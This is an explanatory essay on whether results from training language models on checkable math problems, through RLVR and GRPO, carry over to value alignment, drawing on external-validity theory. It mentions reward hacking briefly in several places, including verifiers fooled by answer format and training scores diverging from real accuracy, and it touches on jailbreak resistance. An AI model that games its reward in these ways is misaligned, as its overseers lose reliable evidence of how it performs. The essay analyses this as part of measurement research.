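# Do Results from Training on Checkable Math Transfer to Value Alignment?

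## What does it mean for a result from math training to transfer to value alignment?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One of the main ways developers improve these models is to give them problems whose answers a program can check, especially math problems, and reward the correct attempts. This works well in mathematics, which is also a convenient subject for research because an experimenter can score a million answers without relying on human judgment.

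People also want a language model to be honest, to decline to help with a crime, and to give sensible advice to someone in a family quarrel. Unlike checkable math problems, such requests rarely come with an answer key, and people often disagree about what a good response would be. Value alignment is the degree to which a model's behavior fits what people would endorse, including where they disagree.

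"Transfer" from math to values can mean two things. Training a model on math may make it behave better or worse on tasks that involve values. Or a conclusion from experiments on math, such as that one training algorithm beats another, may also hold when developers use those algorithms to teach values. Telling these two meanings apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

### How developers train a language model

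Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

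Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. For each example, training raises the probability the model assigns to each next token the demonstrator wrote. After enough examples, the model answers in the right form. SFT is less good at teaching the model when to do something. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of records of people using a search engine, many of whom searched again when the first results were poor. The trained model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered without searching again.

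In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own text instead of a demonstrator's. The model, which researchers call the policy in this setting, produces several attempts at a request. The attempts are scored, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This is called on-policy training because the model has just produced the text it learns from. An update cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes, which is one reason SFT normally comes first.

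Developers use these methods in sequence. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Amazon trained the model of that name. The model went through SFT on about nine million examples and then seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally a stage that rewards responses for matching human preferences. The team put the stages whose rewards are hardest to game first. That order does not protect what the early stages taught, because every later stage changes the same parameters. A finished model's behavior is therefore weak evidence of what its math training did. To isolate that effect, one has to compare the model just before the math stage with the model just after it.

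### The two objectives

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the responses. Developers show people, or another AI system, pairs of responses to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model to score the preferred one higher. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier, which can be a program or a model, scores each answer by comparing it with a known correct one.

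Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write RLHF as the problem of choosing the policy's parameters θ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the corresponding problem for RLVR is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π produces, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy of the model, often the one that came out of SFT. The symbol E stands for an average over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them, and the second term is likewise averaged over prompts. The two lines differ in a single symbol. The reward model r gives the whole response a number and takes no reference answer as input. The verifier v extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if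 it does not. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report that introduced the name RLVR, describes the method in just these terms, as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. (It pays 10 for a correct answer instead of 1.)

The second term in each line is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

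Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. If training doesn't change these probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. The weight β determines how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Researchers usually add the penalty because they distrust the reward. A policy that maximises a learned reward without restraint may find responses that the reward model scores too highly, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Verifiers leave less room for it, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that several recent training recipes drop the penalty when the reward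 is rule-based. Yin and colleagues set β to zero in all their runs, including those with a reward model, so the two families can't be distinguished by whether they use the penalty. Drift can also do harm when the reward is correct. When the *Tulu 3* team loosened the penalty while training against verifiers, the models that moved furthest from their starting point typically had lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations.

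Labels such as "RLVR" are also used more loosely now. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, describes a single "RLVR" stage that covers safety and chat as well as math and code. A finding about "RLVR" from such a pipeline may therefore have little to do with checking answers against a key.

### One update on a math problem

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and one step is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the policy is given the problem "A train covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes. What is its average speed in kilometres per hour?" and writes four solutions. One divides 60 by three quarters and gets 80. Another multiplies the two numbers and gets 45, and the other two get 75 and 105. The verifier compares each final number with the reference answer, 80, and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0.

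GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better that attempt did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The mean μ is 0.25, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some formulations, such as the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation, which would give 1.5 and −0.5.) The algorithm then applies each solution's advantage to all of its tokens, raising the probability of the tokens in the correct solution and lowering it for those in the other three. Clipping limits the size of the update. A solution that reached 80 through two mistakes that canceled out would get the full 1.73, because the verifier checks only the last number.

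If all four solutions are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore strongest when a group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving the train problem would produce a unanimous group of four about 32% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. Two popular variants of GRPO handle σ differently: Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO discards unanimous groups, where σ is zero, and samples others.

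This arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it with a trained reward model, though that model's training labels came from checking answers. A developer can use the same algorithm with scores for kindness or tact.

The scores behave differently, though. If a reward model rates four pieces of advice at 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the advantages are again 1.73 and three times −0.58, as if one piece of advice had been right and the others wrong. A difference within a group nearly always means that one answer was correct and another was not when the scores come from a verifier, but it may be noise when they come from a reward model, and the update is equally strong either way. This is one reason to doubt that a conclusion about GRPO reached on math will hold for values without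 further evidence.

### Why value questions have no answer key

A reward is verifiable when someone can specify the correct answer in advance and write a procedure that recognises it. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* verifier compares the last number in the response with the stored answer. Some instructions are verifiable too. For example, a few lines of code can check whether every sentence ends with an emoji, as instructed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports choosing RLVR over RLHF because a program could unambiguously check responses to every prompt in the training data, which removed the need for a reward model whose noise could overwhelm the training signal.

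Even in mathematics, checking an answer involves choices. When *Tulu 3* checked for the final answer to competition problems in three formats instead of one, reported scores sometimes rose by as much as ten points, with no change in the models. A checker that can't be swayed by flattery may also measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

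Value questions lack such a procedure for at least three reasons, which often occur together but need not.

Some questions have factual answers that everyone would eventually accept, but the answers arrive too late to serve as a reward. How a treatment will affect a particular patient over ten years is one example. Developers use a quicker substitute, often a rubric, which is a list of separately gradable criteria for a response to one prompt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a case where this substitute failed. The prompt asked for a probability that the available evidence could not settle. An honest response would explain why the evidence doesn't support a figure, but a response that treated missing evidence as a probability of zero scored higher on the rubric.

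Other requests have many good answers. A program that compared letters of condolence with one stored letter would reject nearly all the good ones, though readers might still broadly agree on which letters are good.

On other questions, people disagree about what is good. Whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life can be answered in one word, and comparing that word with an answer key would be trivial, but no one has the standing to write the key. People also disagree, though more mildly, about matters well outside ethics. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites work in which expert judges of creative writing reached an agreement of only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more capable checker would help with the ten-year forecast, and a reward for general qualities such as warmth would help with the condolence letter. Neither settles the question about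 the doctor, because somebody still has to decide whose judgements the reward will encode. A reward model only hides that decision by combining the preferences of the people who supplied its training data into a single number.

The math problems used for RLVR usually have none of these difficulties. A value-laden task can have one, two or all three, and an experiment that covers one difficulty is weak evidence about the others. For example, success at training models to write stories is evidence about requests with many good answers, but much weaker evidence about requests where readers disagree on moral grounds.

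### Model transfer and method transfer

Yin and colleagues provide a clear case of model transfer, a change in a trained model's behaviour on tasks unlike those it was trained on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, with a verifier on 5,000 competition math problems. They then tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies to everyday requests with those of a fixed competing model. Its win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, although the training contained no conversation. Training the same base model on chat prompts with a reward model raised the win rate to 61.2%, so math training produced part of the gain that chat training did. Some of the rise from math training may not reflect better conversation, because a base model starts so low that merely learning to give a complete answer could account for it.

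In method transfer, a conclusion about a training method reached in one domain also holds in another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, asked whether algorithms developed for math also do well on moral reasoning. Most of these algorithms push the model towards whatever earns the highest reward. A newer one, FlowRL, spreads probability over many high-scoring answers, and Zhang and colleagues expected that to suit ethics, where several answers may be defensible. They trained models directly on moral dilemmas with rubric scores as the reward. On one of the two models they tried, the average score on realistic dilemmas rose from 0.37 to 0.67 with DAPO, a reward-maximizing algorithm, and to 0.60 with FlowRL. DAPO's strength on math therefore carried over, but FlowRL's reported advantage on math did not. The experiment involved no training on math,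 so it tested only whether conclusions about which algorithm to use transfer between domains.

Neither kind of transfer implies the other. Math training might make models more considerate even if the best algorithm for math were a poor one for teaching consideration. Or the same algorithm might be best for both, even if math training didn't make models more considerate. Researchers can test model transfer by training a model once on math and testing it in another domain, but to test method transfer they have to repeat the comparison between methods, with training in the new domain.

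*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the model scored 69.2 before training, 70.0 after reinforcement learning, and about 42 after SFT on a stronger model's solutions. The KL divergence from the base model was also much smaller after reinforcement learning than after SFT. This is good evidence that the way one trains a model on math affects what it retains elsewhere. The study did not test either method for teaching values, so the claim that reinforcement learning is also the better way to teach them needs a separate argument. That argument would have to address external validity, which is whether an effect found in one study holds for other units, treatments, outcomes or contexts.

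### The outcomes that go by the name of alignment

A further source of confusion is the word "alignment", which the literature applies to at least six kinds of result.

| Outcome | A common way to measure it | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation win rate | A judge model compares two replies to the same request (AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard) | Judges can favour length and style |
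| Instruction following | A program checks explicit constraints (IFEval) | The check ignores whether the reply is wise or even useful |
| Refusals | A classifier labels replies to harmful and harmless requests (HarmBench, XSTest) | Refusing everything gives a perfect score on the harmful requests |
| Honesty | Multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Knowing a fact differs from admitting ignorance |
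| Moral reasoning | A judge model applies rubrics to discussions of dilemmas (MoReBench) | A model can discuss a dilemma well and act badly in one |
| Freedom from reward hacking | Researchers compare the reward earned with the task's real goal | Good conduct under one check says little about weaker checks |

Some of these conflict by design, since a model can't both follow every instruction and refuse the harmful ones. Others are separate. Yin and colleagues point out that their models had no safety training, so a win rate of 61.2% doesn't show what those models would agree to help with.

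Published results show that a model's math score can rise while its safety scores fall. In *Tulu 3*, the final RLVR stage raised the smaller model's score on grade-school math from 84.3 to 87.6, with slight gains in instruction following and in conversation win rate. Over the same stage, its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.1 to 55.0. The safety results were mixed. Resistance to one family of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, dropped from 69.7 to 62.0, while the score on XSTest, which also penalises needless refusals, rose by about a point. These are mostly small changes in a single model, and the stage mixed math with instruction-following exercises, so they cannot show that math training makes models less safe. Earlier training on preferences had lowered the same model's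 safety average by more, from 93.1 to 87.2.

Rufus-Air shows a similar split on a larger scale. Chang and colleagues compared it with the vendor's post-trained version of the same base model. Rufus-Air scored 76.9 on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, while the vendor's version scored 33.6. On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, Rufus-Air won 89.1% of comparisons and the vendor's version won 55.0%. But on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, Rufus-Air won only 53.0%, compared with 60.3% for the vendor's version. Someone who used instruction following to judge general quality would have picked the worse model for writing stories.

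The outcomes also differ in how closely they resemble math. IFEval uses a verifier, and TruthfulQA has a stored answer for every question, so both have checkable answers like a math test, which is the similarity that matters most for training. MoReBench uses criteria that experts wrote instead of stored answers, and win rates depend on a judge's preference. None of the six measures in the table records how a model treats people who disagree with one another about the right answer, though that is part of value alignment.

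## What must hold for a finding in one setting to predict another?

Someone who expects a model to give better advice because training improved its math is applying an experiment's result to a situation the experiment did not cover. Social scientists face the same problem. Suppose an aid programme builds trust in Liberian villages, and a ministry in Guinea wants to know whether to copy it. Researchers split the ministry's problem into two questions, following a distinction Donald Campbell drew in 1957. Internal validity is whether the programme itself caused the change the study measured. External validity is whether the effect would hold elsewhere, such as in Guinea.

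Researchers have long divided external validity into units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In a 1963 textbook quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014), Campbell and Stanley ask "to what populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" an effect extends. Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook lists persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies their framework to trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI.

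Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, stress that validity belongs to an inference and not to a study, so a math experiment may support one prediction and be useless for another. They also distinguish generalisability, which runs from a sample to the population it came from, from transportability, which runs from a sample to a different population. Predicting how a model will do on more competition problems from the same source requires generalisability, while predicting how it will handle a family quarrel requires transportability, which is usually harder to establish. Researchers seldom discuss external validity in detail, even in the social sciences, where the theory is best known. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% mentioned it in some way, but only a handful gave it a dedicated passage.

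### The four dimensions, applied to training on math

| Dimension | What it covers here | What one has to assume to generalise across it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The base models trained | New base models respond to training as similar models in the study did |
| Treatments | Training prompts, reward and algorithm | Differences between the old training and the new do not alter its effect |
| Outcomes | What is scored | The effect on the old score has a known relation to the effect on the new one |
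| Contexts | The situations in which the trained model is tested or used | Differences between the situations do not alter the effect, or the study measured how they do |

The sample size here is the number of base models. Adding a thousand test questions makes one model's score more precise but still leaves a sample of one. A second model may add little evidence if it is closely related to the first. Yin and colleagues and Huan and colleagues, for example, both trained Qwen3 base models, which share a developer and much of their history. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) warns against counting comparisons among related models as independent replications.

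The three parts of a treatment can change separately. A developer might keep GRPO and the math problems but replace the verifier with a reward model. The assumption in the table would then be doubtful, because GRPO can amplify noise in a reward model's scores.

A finding about one outcome may not predict another, even when both concern the quality of care. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes an evaluation in which language models led health workers to rethink their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and in which notes written with AI help made a better impression. In deployment, however, the models did not make the workers better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

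Value-laden outcomes pose a further difficulty because there is no answer key to check the score itself against. Economists have the same problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that no market sells. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts their methods to language models. The most useful method is to check whether answers vary as theory predicts, which requires no true answer. Another method is to compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay, but this has no direct counterpart for a model, which never pays. Researchers can still compare what a model recommends with what it does, but that requires a separate test.

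Context includes details as small as punctuation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes experiments on moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. If a moral preference changes when the options in the same dilemma are relabelled, a researcher has little basis for predicting it in a conversation with a distressed user.

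Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms to the list. Time fits into the four dimensions here because a new model version is a new unit and a new generation of users is a new context. Mechanisms, the causal processes by which treatments work, don't fit in the same way, because every assumption in the table is about whether those processes still operate after something changes. Reynolds explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" describes emeralds that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

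If a model's score on competition problems rises after training, it may have learned to check its reasoning, or it may have learned to finish with an answer in the form the verifier accepts. Only the first gives much reason to expect better advice from the model. Testing it on more competition problems of the same type won't show which it learned, because it would do well on them either way.

### Why math to values is more than one step

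In model transfer, the treatment stays fixed because the model has already been trained on math, but the outcome and the context change. In Yin and colleagues' test, a judge's preference replaced the stored answer, and everyday requests replaced math problems. Method transfer changes more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the training prompts and the reward were also new, and only the algorithms came from earlier work on math.

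A finding that holds after each of two changes separately may not hold after both, because the changes can interact. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment on aid and trust in Liberia in 2000. Its result might carry over to a later year, or to a different measure of trust, without carrying over to a different measure in a later year. Similarly, math training might make a model's explanations of math clearer, and it might keep the model's arithmetic accurate when an upset user asks for help with a debt. Even together, these results would not show that the model speaks well to the user about the debt.

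Those two tests would still be worth running, because they separate changes that usually occur together. The first scores the clarity of a math explanation, which is a new outcome in the same subject. The second checks the arithmetic in an emotional conversation, so the verifier still applies although the context has changed. If the effect held in both tests but failed on advice, that would suggest an interaction between the change in outcome and the change in context.

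Findley and colleagues write the gap between a study's estimate and the truth about a target as a sum:

$$\hat{\delta}_S=\delta_P+b_{S1}+b_{S2}+b_P+b_V.$$

The left side is the effect the study measured, and δ_P is the effect in the target. The terms b_S1 and b_S2 are failures of internal validity, which arise when the treated and untreated groups differed beforehand or would have responded differently to the treatment. The term b_P arises when the units and settings studied differ from those in the target, and b_V arises when the treatments or outcomes differ.

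In a training experiment, a researcher can copy a base model exactly, train one copy and leave the other untrained, which removes b_S1 and b_S2 apart from random variation between training runs. An aid study cannot do this, because nobody can observe the same village both with and without the programme. Copying the model does not reduce b_P or b_V, and moving from math to values can make both of them large.

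Copying the model doesn't guarantee that its score measures what it appears to measure. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) studied a model trained to find a type of relation between proteins in medical abstracts. On the official test set, 62.5% of the relations it reported were real. When experts checked 30 of its confident reports on other abstracts, only six were correct. The model appeared to rely on superficial patterns, such as the distance between the relevant words, which were also present in the test set. This offers an explanation other than the usual one, that the new abstracts differed from the old. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that researchers should establish internal validity before they examine external validity. Findley and colleagues object to treating internal validity as more important, since either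 kind of error can ruin a recommendation. The two positions are compatible, because checking internal validity first doesn't require treating it as more important.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that writers on external validity mostly list threats and rarely state the conditions under which a result carries over. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In their example, a trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect in each age group, and New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, one can estimate the average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

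With a training method t in place of the medical treatment, the formula is

$$P^*(y\mid do(t))=\sum_x P(y\mid do(t),x)\,P^*(x).$$

Here y is the score and x is a trait a base model has before training. The notation do(t) means that an experimenter imposes the training, rather than observing which models received it. An asterisk marks the target. The first factor on the right comes from the experiment, and the second requires only a count of the target models that have each trait. The effect is the difference between the average scores that the formula gives for the new method and the old one.

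Take an invented case in which a new method adds 25 points on base models with heavy math pretraining and 5 points on all others. A research group tries it on a sample in which 80% of the models are of the heavy kind, and reports an average gain of

$$0.8\times 25+0.2\times 5=21.$$

A company wants to use the method on its own collection of models, of which only 20% had heavy math pretraining. Its average gain will be

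$$0.2\times 25+0.8\times 5=9.$$

The research group measured correctly, but the company would still be wrong to expect 21 points. The 12-point difference between that and the correct figure of 9 comes entirely from the mix of models. The company can work out the 9 without training anything if the group publishes its results by type, but not if it publishes only the average.

The calculation depends on the strong assumption that models of the same type gain the same amount in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily this assumption fails by replacing age with language skill, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, people with equal skill in the two cities differ in age and so respond differently. When the two cities have the same age distribution, weighting by skill makes the estimate worse, and the correct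 estimate is the unadjusted Los Angeles average.

"Heavy math pretraining" could be a label of this kind. The gain from GRPO may depend on how often a base model already solves the training problems, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the company's developers use "heavy" more loosely, and their heavy models gain only 15 points, the average gain is 7 instead of 9, and the company could not have foreseen this from the published data.

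An effect can differ between two types of unit without the type causing the difference. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* recommends assigning the suspected trait independently of the treatment where possible. For language models, this would mean pretraining otherwise identical models with and without much math, then applying both training methods to each. Few groups could afford to do this with large models, but small models would be a start.

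The trait x must also be one that the training can't change. Answer length after training would be a poor choice, since the method may itself lengthen answers. The weights would then have to match how common each length would be in the target after training, which can't be found by counting untrained models.

Pearl and Bareinboim handle more complicated cases with selection diagrams. The researcher draws the causes of the outcome as a network of arrows and marks every variable whose causes might work differently in the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its causes work the same way in both. If every variable is marked, the experiment provides no information about the target setting. AI researchers have been slow to adopt these tools, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) observes about research on the inner workings of models. Its example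 is an internal adjustment that makes one model more honest on one set of prompts but may not work on other prompts or in other models.

### What reweighting cannot repair

In the invented case, the company and the research group care about the same outcome, a math score. Suppose that the company cares instead about ratings of the advice its models give, and that the method raises those ratings by 2 points on the heavy models and lowers them by 3 on the others. The company's average change is

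$$0.2\times 2+0.8\times(-3)=-2.$$

We could not have predicted this by reweighting the math results, because a weighted average of 25 and 5 always lies between 5 and 25. The formula changes how much each type of model counts, but y is still a math score. Predicting ratings of advice from math scores requires evidence about how the method affects both.

A type of model missing from the source causes a different problem. Suppose 30% of the company's models have already had extensive conversational training, which none of the research group's had, while 20% are heavy and 50% are of the other original type. The formula now needs the gain for the conversational models, and the experiment contains no such number. Calling it u, the average gain on math is

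$$0.2\times 25+0.5\times 5+0.3u=7.5+0.3u.$$

If the company assumes that u lies between −20 and 20, the answer lies between 1.5 and 13.5. That range comes from the company's assumption about u, not from anything the research group measured.

Reweighting is more useful when the people who judge the responses change. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) considers evaluations that rely on crowdworkers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, when the eventual users may be older. Its method gives more weight to ratings that better represent the users. It also trains a model to predict human ratings, partly from the scores of an AI judge told to answer as a person of a given background. Under the method's other assumptions, the estimate is valid if either the weights or the predictions are good enough. One of those assumptions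 is that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both settings, which is the transport formula's assumption applied to raters. If older people find a response less helpful than younger people do, and the study includes enough of both, reweighting can correct the average helpfulness rating, but it can't estimate how fair users would find the response.

When the outcome does change, researchers can try to learn the relation between the old score and the new one, then test whether it holds elsewhere. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) does this for two kinds of AI rating. It uses one model's responses to learn how to predict an expensive judge's ratings from cheap scores, then checks whether the average error is still zero for other models. On about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, the prediction worked for three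 models meant to be helpful (a copy of the original, a premium model and a version with a different prompt). For a model set up to be unhelpful, the predicted ratings were too high by 0.31 on average. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a cheap score to detect a change in conduct, although the expensive judge was GPT-5, not a person.

### Size and direction

Effect generalisation is the claim that a study's result, after any adjustment, predicts the size of an effect in a new setting. Sign generalisation is the weaker claim that the effect has the same direction in the new setting, whatever its size. In the company's original case, the unadjusted figure of 21 had the right sign but was a poor guide to size.

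From results in math, one can usually hope to predict at most the direction of an effect on value alignment, not its size. Ten points of accuracy on a math test and ten points of win rate are different quantities, and Reynolds notes that putting two measures on one numerical scale doesn't make them the same. Direction is often all a developer needs. For example, knowing which of two algorithms does better may be enough to choose between them. But a developer deciding whether a loss of safety is tolerable needs to know its size, because the direction is the same whether the loss is slight or disastrous.

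Even the direction of an effect can change when the outcome being measured stays the same. If the method added 25 points on heavy models and took 5 away from the others, the research group's sample would still show an average gain of 19, but a target with 10% heavy models would show an average loss of 2. If every type of model gains, any mixture of those types also gains. A gain of 4 points on each of several quite different base models is therefore better evidence about direction than an average gain of 30 that includes losses on a few of them.

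The direction of an effect can reverse when the outcome changes. FlowRL had a reported advantage on math, but it did worse than DAPO on one of the two models that Zhang and colleagues trained on moral dilemmas.

Social scientists have used large collections of studies to examine how far results generalise. Collins, in *Generalisability*, describes Eva Vivalt's review of 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. It used 15,024 effect estimates to examine how well some results for a programme predict the sign of others. Findley and colleagues credit the review with some evidence that effect sizes generalise, but point out that it can't correct for how researchers chose their sites or for measures that failed to capture the intended concept. Tyson and a co-author prove that comparing the sizes of two results is relevant to a different kind of external validity than comparing their signs,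 and that replications can mislead when researchers pay too little attention to each study's design. For example, an experiment on math and another on moral dilemmas might agree in sign only because they used different comparison methods. Statistical tests of sign generalisation have the same problem.

### When two sound findings do not make a chain

People often use an intermediate claim to infer a training method's effect on values from its effect on math scores. Suppose one study finds that method A produces higher math scores than method B, and another finds that released models with higher math scores give better moral advice. These two findings do not establish that method A improves moral advice.

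Support for each of two inferences is not enough to support the inference that joins them, a general rule Reynolds calls a non-composition principle. He proposes comparing the studies by what they tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The studies here already differ in what they tested, since the first scored base models after one stage of training and the second scored finished products that had also been through conversational and safety training.

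The chain can fail even if all five match. Write m for the method, s for the math score and a for the quality of advice. The prediction requires

$$P(a\mid m)=\sum_s P(a\mid s,m)\,P(s\mid m).$$

The second study gives the quality of advice at each math score, P(a | s), but the formula needs it for each combination of score and method. P(a | s) can be used instead if, among models with the same math score, the quality of advice doesn't depend on the method. This condition fails if method A gains its extra points by making the model terse.

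Reynolds gives a commercial example of an untested link. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools retrieved their material from trusted databases. A later evaluation of two large vendors' tools found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been excellent, but the vendors had offered no evidence about how the tools used them.

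It is often easier to measure the outcome of interest directly than to infer it from a finding in another setting, at least for model transfer, where the trained model already exists.

### Are models a sample of anything?

A serious objection to applying any of this theory to AI is that the relevant populations are not well defined. Talking about a population assumes that we could, in principle, list its members and sample from them. Elangovan and colleagues note that the broader populations behind popular language benchmarks have no clear definition, so nobody can say where a result is meant to apply. The problem is worse for base models. Researchers choose them because they are open, cheap and familiar. Many are descendants or relatives of one another, and the models that matter most for a prediction may not exist yet. On this view, P*(x) describes nothing, and a margin of error calculated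 across eight models has no meaning.

The best reply is that generalisation never depended on random sampling alone. Findley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers almost always reject formal random sampling as impractical, and that no one can choose treatments and outcomes at random even in principle, so theory has to connect the treatments and outcomes studied with those of interest. In the guide *External Validity*, Trochim describes sampling as one of two main ways to support a generalisation. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula requires the share of each type in the target and a reason to think that each type responds the same way in both settings. Neither requires the source models to have been drawn at random.

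The target can also be narrow. Reynolds treats a population as a rule for including cases, which a developer can write down. The rule might cover, for example, the open base models of 3 to 15 billion parameters that a particular hospital could run next year. With such a rule, researchers can at least check how the studied models differ from the intended ones, and then choose models deliberately. Findley and colleagues recommend looking for cases where an effect is least likely, since a result that holds there should hold more widely. A model that already converses well would be a harder test of the claim that math training improves conversation than the base model Yin and colleagues used, which had so much room to improve.

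The objection still applies to the common practice of averaging results over, say, eight related models and reporting a margin of error as if they had been drawn at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises reading a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general. In a math experiment, the configuration includes the base model, training problems, verifier, algorithm, test and prompt wording.

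## Are the gains on math real gains?

Any prediction about a model's values based on its math training starts with a reported gain on math. Suppose a model's score rises by 20 points after RLVR, and its developer concludes that rewarding correct answers taught it to reason more carefully. That conclusion could be wrong because the score might have risen nearly as much under a different reward, or because the model might score higher without being any better at math. In either case, the developer loses the reason for expecting more careful advice from the model, and it is too early to ask whether the gain transfers.

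Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that many headline gains are still provisional. They accept that RLVR works on tasks a program can check, but they criticize leaked test problems, unequal numbers of attempts and noisy scores. The primary studies mostly support these criticisms.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

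In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what an answer key contributes by taking it away. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with heavy math pretraining, under five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
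| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Compared with no training, the answer key seems to be worth 29.1 points. Compared with random rewards, it is worth 7.7.

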